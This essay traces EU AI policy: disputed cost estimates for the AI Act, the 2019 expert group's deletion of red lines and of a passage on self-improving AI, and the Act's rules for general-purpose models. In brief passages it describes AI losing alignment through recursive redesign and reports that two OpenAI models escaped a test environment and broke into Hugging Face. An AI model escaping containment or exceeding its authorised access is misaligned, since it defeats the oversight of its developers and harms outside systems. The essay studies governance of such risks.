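Economists routinely estimate the cost of road injuries and air pollution, and they could have done the same for some rights harms, such as the wages that applicants lose to a biased hiring system. PwC estimated the value of better products despite poor data. Demand probably explains part of why such benefits were estimated and these harms were not. PwC wrote that its 2017 report made a "compelling case for AI investment", and it was using the research to advise clients.

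The expected cost of a catastrophe is harder to estimate. As an illustration, suppose an AI-enabled disaster would destroy a tenth of world output in 2030. On PwC's baseline, the expected loss would be 114 billion dollars if the disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening, and 1.1 trillion if it had a 10 percent chance. Nobody in 2017 could have defended either probability, so an official who used one of these figures would have looked more foolish than one who quoted PwC.

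The same imbalance appears in work that supported regulation. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, reviewed evidence that AI can damage every fundamental right in the EU's charter. It described discrimination, manipulation, surveillance and unfair trials mostly in words, but reported the cost of preventing them to the nearest euro. It estimated that human oversight, the requirement most closely related to loss of control, would cost €7,764 for an average system.

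The researchers also analysed a public consultation in which respondents could name the uses of AI that worried them most. Respondents named autonomous weapons 41 times, biometric identification 34 times and critical infrastructure 28 times. They were therefore raising dangers beyond privacy and bias, but these counts cannot be compared with cost estimates in euros.

Opponents of regulation also cited effects they could not measure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2021), an American think tank, warned of "unquantifiable costs" from the AI Act, including lost investment and the emigration of entrepreneurs. It listed these in addition to a total in euros, while the harms to rights had no such total.

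### What the AI Act would cost

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its main duties would apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. The Commission had hired the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the cost of compliance. Renda and colleagues, researchers at these organizations, wrote the study.

Renda and colleagues assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated the minutes of staff time that each requirement would take, priced that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's value. They then multiplied this percentage by forecasts of AI investment in Europe to estimate the overall cost.

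In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, used the study to reach a much larger total in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also wrote that the law would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent and that a small firm with one high-risk product could face costs of up to €400,000. The news site Tech Monitor described ITIF as pro-industry.

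Two months later the researchers at CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), which gives two main reasons why the €31 billion estimate was wrong. First, most of the costs apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 percent of the total. Second, the 17 percent figure applies in full only to a company that does none of the required work already, and most companies at least check that their systems are accurate.

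The table adds up the study's yearly figures for the EU to show how much each assumption matters. Every row uses the higher of the study's two forecasts of AI investment. The 35 percent row is a separate calculation that treats all AI in "high-risk" sectors as high-risk, using Mueller's own estimate of those sectors' share of the economy.

| Systems covered | Allowance for work companies already do | Cost, 2021–2025 |
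|---|---|---|
| All | No | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35 percent | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| 10 percent | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10 percent | Yes | €2.4 billion |
| 10 percent, plus the cost of certification | Yes | €4.4 billion |

The CEPS researchers were therefore right about the main point. Mueller's total would apply only if the law covered every AI system in Europe, which the Commission had not proposed. Even his own broad reading of "high-risk" gives little more than a quarter of that total.

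Their own total is also uncertain because it assumed a 10 percent share, and Renda and colleagues wrote that the true proportion was unknown. They left out the cost of outside lawyers and of waiting for certification before selling a product. Mueller told *Wired*, in *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk, which was a fair description. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, criticised both the Commission's analysis and Mueller's, though they called the Center for Data Innovation a lobbyist.

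The reply was less convincing on small firms. CEPS suggested that Mueller had reached €400,000 by adding a one-off cost of €330,000 to a yearly cost of €71,400. But the study adds the same two costs itself, and Mueller used the top of the resulting range. That range is €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees that has to set up a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for controlling how it makes its products.

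Mueller's claim that the law would consume 40 percent of a small firm's profits implies a profit of about €1 million on a turnover of €10 million. But most of the cost falls in the first year, and in later years it would be closer to 7 percent of profits. A firm of 50 people that already had a quality system would pay €159,000 to €202,000 to bring its first product to market. According to the *Wired* article, Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such systems. The underlying figures came largely from two interviews with one expert on medical software at Philips, though six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic.

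The larger figures continued to circulate after the correction. *How businesses should respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Gragousian, 2022), published on the World Economic Forum's website in February, said that the Act would add 17 percent to "all AI spending" and cut a small firm's profits by 40 percent. Gragousian worked for DataRobot, which sells AI software.

In March 2026 the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) for moving machinery and medical devices to a lighter part of the Act and delaying the Act's deadlines. The headline uses the old total, and the article repeats the 40 percent of profits and the 20 percent fall in investment. It doesn't cite Mueller, so the link is an inference. It cites the Commission's study for the claim that a firm with 50 workers would face initial costs of at least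 €320,000. In the study, such a firm would pay at most €319,000, including the first year of running costs, which Bonefeld-Dahl adds separately.

Neither total for 2021 to 2025 came true, because the duties on high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

Both sides were arguing about how much it would cost businesses to protect people from particular uses of AI. Their shared cost model also had no good way to represent a very capable general-purpose system. The researchers estimated the number of AI systems by dividing total investment by €170,000, so a system that cost €17 million would count as a hundred ordinary products. The calculation would not reflect that such a system might pose a different kind of danger.

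### Evidence on industry influence

Companies also influence policy in ways other than publishing numbers, and much of this happens in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American civil society organisations, and four with experts at European and British organisations. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

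The researchers asked which channels industry was using to influence American policy. Agenda-setting, which includes steering discussion towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and managing the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Influence through the media and officials' deference to high-status people in the industry each came up in 7.

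Agenda-setting is the channel most relevant to missing risks, and its top ranking supports the idea that interests exert influence partly through framing. But interviewees chose from a list of mechanisms the researchers had shown them, which makes it easier to agree that each one exists. The counts also measure what experts believed about a period after ChatGPT, when lobbying on general-purpose models was already intense, so they cannot show that companies kept loss of control out of the 2018 strategies.

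Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy by bending it to private ends against the public interest. They worried more about weak rules or none than about strict rules that keep out competitors. This counts somewhat against the accusation that large companies talk up extreme risks to get regulation that suits them, at least as a description of what the companies mainly sought.

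Later research is mixed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture. They found that one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation, a blunt version of the innovation-versus-rights framing. However, a collection of instances cannot show how often companies tried to influence policy and failed.

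Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the more specific suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and those from universities cited about eight times as many research articles as those from companies.

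Companies were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. About half of all commenters did so, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses.

So companies do not seem to dominate the formal record through the volume of evidence they submit. They may not need to, since, as Tran and colleagues point out, they can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. The study also excluded reports attached to comments, so it would not have counted a consultancy forecast that a company submitted that way.

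### Governments that already wanted growth

The forecasts may have had little effect, with governments that wanted growth quoting whichever number supported them. The timing partly supports this view, since Canada adopted its strategy in March 2017, before PwC published its $15.7 trillion forecast. Officials also didn't need a precise figure to argue that a country must adopt AI or fall behind, and they made that argument about defence and social stability, for which consultancies had offered no figures.

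Governments that wanted to regulate could also be selective. The department that prepared the AI Act paid for the study that produced the lower cost estimate. The study assumed that 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, the midpoint of the Commission's own expected range of 5 to 15 percent. This assumption suited the department, but that does not make it wrong, and CEPS defended it openly.

The records discussed here contain no case of a government that planned one thing, received an estimate and then did another, which is the evidence needed to show that a number changed a decision. The growth forecasts probably helped officials justify spending they already favoured, and trade associations could quote the cost estimates when they asked for delay.

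The lack of cost estimates is also a poor explanation for why early AI policy neglected loss of control. In 2018, privacy and discrimination harms had no cost estimates either, yet many strategies mentioned them. Missing estimates can help explain why harms of every kind got less attention than growth, but something else must explain why officials named some of these harms and not others.

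## How the EU expert group cut long-term risk from its 2019 ethics guidelines

Governments seldom publish drafts of their AI strategies, so it is hard to tell whether officials considered a danger and dropped it or never thought of it. But the expert group that wrote the European Union's first AI ethics guidelines published a draft in December 2018, which included a passage on AI that improves itself and stops following human values. The group cut most of that passage from the final version of April 2019, and some members told journalists why.

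### A group of 52, half of them from industry

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to write ethics guidelines, followed by recommendations on policy and investment. Neither document would be legally binding. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, counted 52 members, 23 of them from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With trade associations included, industry had 26 members, or half the group. The group also had four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

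EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, perhaps because its count included people who joined later. It found only six civil society organisations. Internal documents showed that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

At least nine of the academics and civil society representatives had links to institutions that received money from large technology companies. One was Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe and later led the Commission's study of what the AI Act would cost. Another was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose laboratory received funding from Google and Microsoft. Both told EUobserver that the money had not affected their advice.

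Industry did not win every argument. When Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the European text, other members refused.

### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

In October 2018 the group met in Helsinki and planned guidelines in four parts: core values, implementation, a checklist and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The meeting slides, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), also list McKinsey and Accenture as a "help-line" for fact-finding but do not show whether anyone used it.

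Group members Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, took charge of the red lines. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are machines.

Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI. She singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, for getting the term "red lines" removed.

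Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver. Her statement on the finished guidelines, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praises the group's diversity and hard work to find consensus, and does not mention red lines.

Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, so their account needs outside support, and the documents provide some of it. Ten weeks after the Helsinki meeting, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI" instead of one on red lines. That section gave as examples the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to forbid. Microsoft had no seat in the group but belonged to DIGITALEUROPE. A senior Microsoft official wrote in a public comment that the group had "taken the right approach", according to a *Wired* article republished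 by the Michael Dukakis Institute.

The group also weakened its demands under the new heading. For citizen scoring, it asked for a transparent procedure and, ideally, a way to opt out. But an earlier section of the same chapter still contained the statement that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The group had evidently not yet decided whether it was writing prohibitions or advice.

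### What the December draft said about self-improving AI

Section 5.5 of the draft, "Potential longer-term concerns", was last on the list. It described all existing AI as specialised and reliant on human engineers to specify its targets. It then named three developments that "still seem to belong to the very distant future": artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

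A footnote explained the danger of the last of these. A general AI system might design a more powerful successor, which might then design another. Even if the first engineers had carefully built human values into their system, those values might not survive each redesign, and the system could "lose alignment with human values". The footnote added that this did not apply to current systems or to systems that merely improve with experience.

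This describes part of one route to loss of control. It explains how a system might come to act against its makers' intentions, but not why people would be unable to correct it or switch it off.

The other two developments were conscious machines and moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own ethical judgements and act on them. Conscious machines might suffer in large numbers or have rights that people would have to respect, and moral agents might undermine human responsibility. Putting all three developments in one sentence probably hurt the passage, because it gave members who found machine consciousness fanciful a reason to dismiss the other two.

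The draft argued for taking these scenarios seriously because the potential harm could be very high, even though their probability "may from today's perspective be very low". It proposed to keep them under consideration and invest in reducing uncertainty about them. The only restriction it suggested on research was a remark in the footnote that work on self-improving AI should meet safety conditions.

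This reasoning has a weakness. The draft also compared such risks to "black swans", events so rare that scientists cannot compute their probability. But without that probability, nobody can be confident that it is very low. The argument also gives no way to decide how much to spend, or on which of many imaginable disasters, so a sceptical member could accept every step and still think the money should go elsewhere.

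In a note at the head of the section on critical concerns, the group said its members had not agreed on how worrying the listed areas were. In a second note, which covered only the long-term passage, it called that passage "highly controversial". It asked the public for views in both notes.

None of the five critical concerns dealt with catastrophic misuse by terrorists or criminals. The closest was autonomous weapons, where the group warned of an uncontrollable arms race between countries and industries. The group had never included a passage on engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids in this list, so there was none to cut.

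### What the consultation brought in

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports more than 500 comments on the draft. Officials also held meetings, including one with religious and non-religious organisations on 9 January (European Commission, *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The number of comments does not show how many people wrote about long-term risk or which side they took.

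In its response, *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the European Humanist Federation called it "highly alarming" that the experts could not agree on basic threats, and suspected that the economic benefits of AI lay behind the dispute. It also objected that the group had asserted, without convincing evidence, that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

Under the heading "Long term risks", however, the federation wrote mostly about discrimination and patients' autonomy, citing biased photo labelling, job advertisements that favoured men, and commercial influence on medical advice. It briefly mentioned autonomous weapons and terrorists who might exploit advertising algorithms, but did not discuss self-improving AI. The framing hypothesis would predict this focus even from an organisation that wanted more attention to long-term risk, though one submission out of more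 than 500 is weak evidence.

The federation did ask elsewhere for humans to be able to intervene at all times, especially when lives are at stake. It also suggested a European observatory to collect incident reports, as is done in aviation and nuclear power. Both ideas would help with a system that people were losing control of, even though the federation was thinking of loans and hospitals.

### The footnote that remained

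By 19 March 2019 Metzinger had given up on both parts of the text. In slides for an event at the European Parliament (Metzinger, 2019), he complained that no non-negotiable red lines were left, that industry had dominated the work and that the guidelines were "short-sighted". He listed general AI among the unsolved issues.

The final guidelines, published on 8 April, kept only a few sentences on long-term risk. They say that one can hypothesise long-term concerns, that the possibility of black swans is a reason to keep them in mind, and that the subject calls for regular assessment. The group cut the explanation of how a self-improving system could lose its values and the call to invest in reducing the uncertainty. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they reported that the long-term section had "disappeared completely" except for a footnote.

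In the remaining footnote, the group wrote that some people consider general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence or "transformative AI" to be examples of long-term concerns, while many others believe these to be unrealistic. In December the group had reported a disagreement without saying which side was larger. In April it contrasted "some" with "many others", so a reader would learn that most experts doubted the danger but not what the danger was.

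Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The published account of this cut does not present industry as the main opponent. The article does not make clear who told the journalists about the threat, and it includes no reply from either academic. Floridi's later comment to EUobserver was about funding. The threat is therefore unconfirmed. The report of it probably came from the losing side and may leave out objections that Floridi and Dignum would have wanted to explain.

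If Floridi and Dignum did threaten to leave, the group had good reason to take it seriously. The draft's five ethical principles, from "do good" to "operate transparently", came from a 2018 paper by the AI4People project. Floridi was the paper's first author and Dignum was a co-author, so publishing the guidelines after both had left would have been awkward.

The main text kept some provisions for keeping AI under control. The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. The December draft was more detailed and called for more testing and stricter governance as a system gained autonomy. These requirements suit a hospital's diagnostic software. They assume that the person overseeing the system can understand what it is doing and that the system will not resist. The deleted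 footnote had questioned whether a system's goals would stay as its designers left them.

### Which deletions were reversed

Several of the proposed red lines returned in the EU AI Act of 2024, though not all of them returned as bans.

| Subject | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Transparency and, ideally, an opt-out | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
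| Identification by face | Strong concern unless law or core values clearly justify it | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| Covert AI systems | People should be able to know they are dealing with a machine | A duty to tell them, not a ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Military systems excluded |
| Self-improving general AI | Keep under consideration and fund research | No specific rule, but duties on the most powerful general-purpose models |

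The group itself began the reversal on scoring when it published its policy advice in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. The advice contained 33 recommendations by the European Commission's count, including a call to ban AI-enabled scoring of individuals on a mass scale. Companies had resisted the words "red lines" in the ethics guidelines, but the same group, with half its members still from industry, asked for a prohibition in its policy advice. Pachl nevertheless told EUobserver that the recommendations on regulation ended up "rather watered-down".

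Autonomous weapons fared worst. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI regulation, which Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, attacked in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the white paper ignored weapons entirely, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on a ban, and asked whether the arms industry had intervened. A more mundane explanation is that defence remains largely a matter for the member states, so a market regulation was an unlikely place for a ban on weapons.

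Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also disliked the white paper's plan to reserve strict checks for "high-risk" sectors, because software moves between sectors and its risks change over time. Sætra and Danaher later raised a similar objection to the draft AI Act.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned social scoring by public authorities and drew on five of the group's seven requirements, but it included no duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties only after the release of ChatGPT. The red lines came back within about two years, once the Commission was writing a law, but lawmakers did not act on the long-term concerns until there was public evidence of what the models could do.

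In 2018 Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines covered particular uses of AI, and self-improving AI was a separate matter. The two subjects have since merged. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on discussions held in Athens in 2025, lists loss of control, biological and nuclear threats, offensive hacking and autonomous weapons among the areas where participants wanted red lines.

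### Lobbying, disbelief and the power to walk out

Metzinger called what had happened "ethics washing". In a speech to university leaders reported by Times Higher Education, he explained that companies organise and cultivate ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law. He also applied the term to a Facebook-funded institute in Munich and to governments that set up advisory bodies as a substitute for regulation.

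In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. In a longer extract, published as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks.

There is some evidence that the ethics guidelines delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would not be ready in time, and that this suited DIGITALEUROPE. But the Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines and based part of it on them, so the guidelines did not replace regulation, even if companies had hoped they would.

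Ethics washing also does not explain well why the long-term passage was cut. The passage asked for research and imposed nothing on companies, so business had little reason to fight it. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) endorsed Metzinger's complaints about industry and shared his disappointment. Häggström had helped Metzinger prepare text for the guidelines, without success, but in his short account he does not name a company that objected to the subject of long-term risk.

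Google's funding of Floridi may still have had an indirect influence. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that funding need not change anyone's opinion, because academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for it. That could produce a committee that is lenient on facial recognition, but it is less clear why it would produce one that doubts general AI, since Google owned DeepMind, a laboratory whose stated aim was to build it.

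Disbelief in the long-term scenarios is the better explanation for this cut. The group recorded its doubts in both versions of the text, and even Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely. He and his opponents disagreed about whether such an unlikely disaster belonged in an ethics document. In early 2019, neither side could point to a system that came close to redesigning itself.

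The guidelines were not binding, so the lack of a legal basis cannot explain the cut. The innovation-versus-rights framing explains only part of it. Throughout the draft, respect for rights was presented as a way to earn trust, which would lead people to adopt AI and so bring growth. The draft defined a critical concern as a use of AI that conflicts with the rights and principles in its first chapter, and a self-improving system is not a use and has no particular victim. The draft included a passage on long-term risk anyway. The framing made that passage look out of place, but the group removed it only because members objected.

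The group's procedure may have mattered as much as its members' opinions. It was trying to produce a text that all of them could sign, so a determined minority could get a sentence removed. In both disputes, the side that reportedly threatened to leave got its way. Metzinger, who wanted both the red lines and the long-term passage, stayed in the group and got neither.

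## The EU AI Act, from uses to general-purpose models

In April 2021, two years after its expert group published the ethics guidelines, the European Commission proposed a binding law on AI. The proposal contained no duties aimed at general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The AI Act that became law in 2024 has a chapter on these models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of the most powerful ones if they neglect risks such as loss of control. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were the core of the original proposal.

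### A market law about uses

The EU may legislate only where its treaties allow it, and the Commission based the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to replace differing national ones so that goods and services move freely. The proposal's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), gives its purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market". Health, safety and fundamental rights follow as public interests that the law would also protect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* likewise begins with the benefits of AI, including "key competitive advantages" for companies.

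This legal basis encouraged the drafters to think of AI as a product, though it also allowed rules on extreme risks, since the EU regulates hazardous chemicals under the same article. The drafters took their method from the product-safety laws for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, the manufacturer declares what a product is for, checks the risks of that use and documents the result before selling it. The AI Act calls the declared use the "intended purpose".

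The proposal banned some AI systems, such as those used for social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk if they were safety components in regulated products, such as surgical robots, or if their purpose fell within one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. For chatbots and a few other systems, the proposal required only disclosure of the use of AI. It imposed no new duties on the rest.

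The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, give buyers instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. Each duty depends on the system's intended purpose. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows roughly who will be affected, so it can test whether the software ranks equally qualified men and women alike. If a system has no specific purpose, it is unclear what it should be accurate at or which people the test data should include.

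### Why GPT-3 fell outside the proposal

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The model could draft advertisements, summarise contracts or comment on job applications, and OpenAI sold access to it without designating it for any particular use. A software supplier that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet all the duties for high-risk systems. OpenAI would have had none, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared later attempts to fit such models into the law to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

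For discrimination, the original logic is reasonable. A biased model treats someone unfairly only when somebody uses it to make a decision, and the supplier of a hiring tool is best placed to know about the job and the applicants. But the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) pointed out a gap in this logic. A single general-purpose system might be the basis for hundreds of products. If it had an anti-Muslim bias, as researchers had found in one such system, the bias could spread to all of them, and a small company building one of those products might be unable to remove it.

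The logic works much worse for loss of control. A system that acts against its operators' intentions has by definition departed from its intended purpose, so its declared purpose is a poor guide to the danger. Developers may also not know what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs, although OpenAI had trained it to process ordinary language.

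Harm can also occur before there is a product. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). A law that applies only when a company puts a product on the market would not cover a model at that stage.

Someone who misuses an AI system to cause a catastrophe does not follow the provider's instructions. The proposal required providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for high-risk systems. The provider of a language model that could help someone plan an attack would not have had this duty unless it had also intended the model for a listed use.

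### The Council drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal went to the Council of the EU, where ministers represent the member states, and to the directly elected European Parliament. Each had to adopt its own version before the two negotiated a common text.

Slovenia was the first holder of the Council's six-month rotating presidency to deal with general-purpose AI. In November 2021 it circulated a compromise text, Council of the EU (2021), with a new Article 52a. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the accompanying recital stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The text made the gap in the original proposal explicit by leaving these systems outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application.

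France reversed the approach in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes how the new draft deleted the Slovenian article and imposed some of the high-risk duties on general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The French Presidency of the Council of the EU (2022) justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Developers would also have to help companies comply with the Act when those companies built products on their systems.

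The Council, now chaired by the Czech Republic, agreed its position on 6 December 2022. It kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to decide later, through implementing acts, how the high-risk duties should apply to them. ChatGPT, released six days earlier, had little to do with this provision. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that it was already in an earlier Czech draft.

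Governments had therefore been discussing general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT, but mainly who should pay for compliance. The duties they considered had been designed for hiring software and credit scoring. Extending them to GPT-3 would have made it more accurate and better documented, but would not necessarily have required anyone to test whether it could help with a cyberattack.

### Parliament's foundation models

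The Council narrowed the law's scope and put more emphasis on innovation, while Parliament widened the scope and added safeguards for rights, according to slides by Mazzini (2025), the Commission official who led the drafting of the proposal. Their dispute was largely the familiar one between growth and rights. Parliament also added rules for foundation models, its term for models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

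Members of Parliament had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT made the issue more pressing. In early 2023 some of them wanted to add AI-generated text that could pass for human writing to the list of high-risk uses. In March the lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk when they produced complex text without human oversight. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would label many harmless activities high-risk. His objection had merit, because asking a chatbot to draft a letter, for example, is usually harmless.

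On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a different solution, Article 28b, which created separate duties for foundation models without classifying them as high-risk. Developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to disclose that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

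This broke with the intended-purpose logic, since the duties applied to the model however its buyers used it. But the list of risks still closely resembled a list of rights and public values. "Safety" could cover loss of control and biological weapons, but the article did not name either.

### The revolt of November 2023

The Commission, Council and Parliament then negotiated in private. By October 2023 they were considering a stricter tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities exceeded the state of the art and which people might not yet fully understand. These models would need regular checks by outside experts. The idea was closer to a safety framing than anything in the earlier drafts, because the strictest duties would depend on what a model could do. A Council note before that month's meeting set out possible compromises on foundation models and on who should supervise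 them.

In November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk lay in the applications of AI, not in the technology. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct and publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and limits. At first there would be no penalties for breaking the code. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this resistance, and at the end of November the three governments still did not support Spain's compromise, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

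National industry was part of the reason. France had Mistral AI, a start-up that began in May 2023 and raised 105 million euros within four weeks, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised Mistral from its founding, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, told a meeting of officials and companies from the three countries that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

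This version of the innovation-versus-rights framing left out rights almost entirely. Accepting the claim that risk lies in uses would have restored the Act's 2021 approach, and the claim also suited companies that built models.

In December the negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have basic duties and that a smaller group would also have to manage "systemic risk". The duties would be lighter for open-source models unless they posed systemic risk, which helped Mistral with its smaller models. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU had explained in a note that such rules would need more centralised supervision than the rest of the law. The new AI Office within the Commission would provide it.

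### Systemic risk and the threshold of 10^25 operations

Under the Act, systemic risk comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be large in scale, which excludes cases such as a chatbot giving one person bad legal advice. A risk can reach that scale because the model is widely used, or because its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society could spread through the many products built on it.

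Capabilities are hard to measure before a model is finished, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common approximation for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

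6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

GPT-3's training therefore used about one thirty-second of the threshold amount of compute. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, would use a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3, or about 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and the presumption would apply.

In TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, the legal scholar Ho Chih-hsing questioned what justifies counting GPT-4 as a systemic risk but not GPT-3.5. Any numerical limit has this problem. A more serious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. But the threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change it. The main advantage of measuring computing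 is that a company can calculate it before training begins.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They have to notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Supervision can therefore start before anyone has sold a product or declared an intended purpose.

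The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers who sign must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning the use of AI to attack computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

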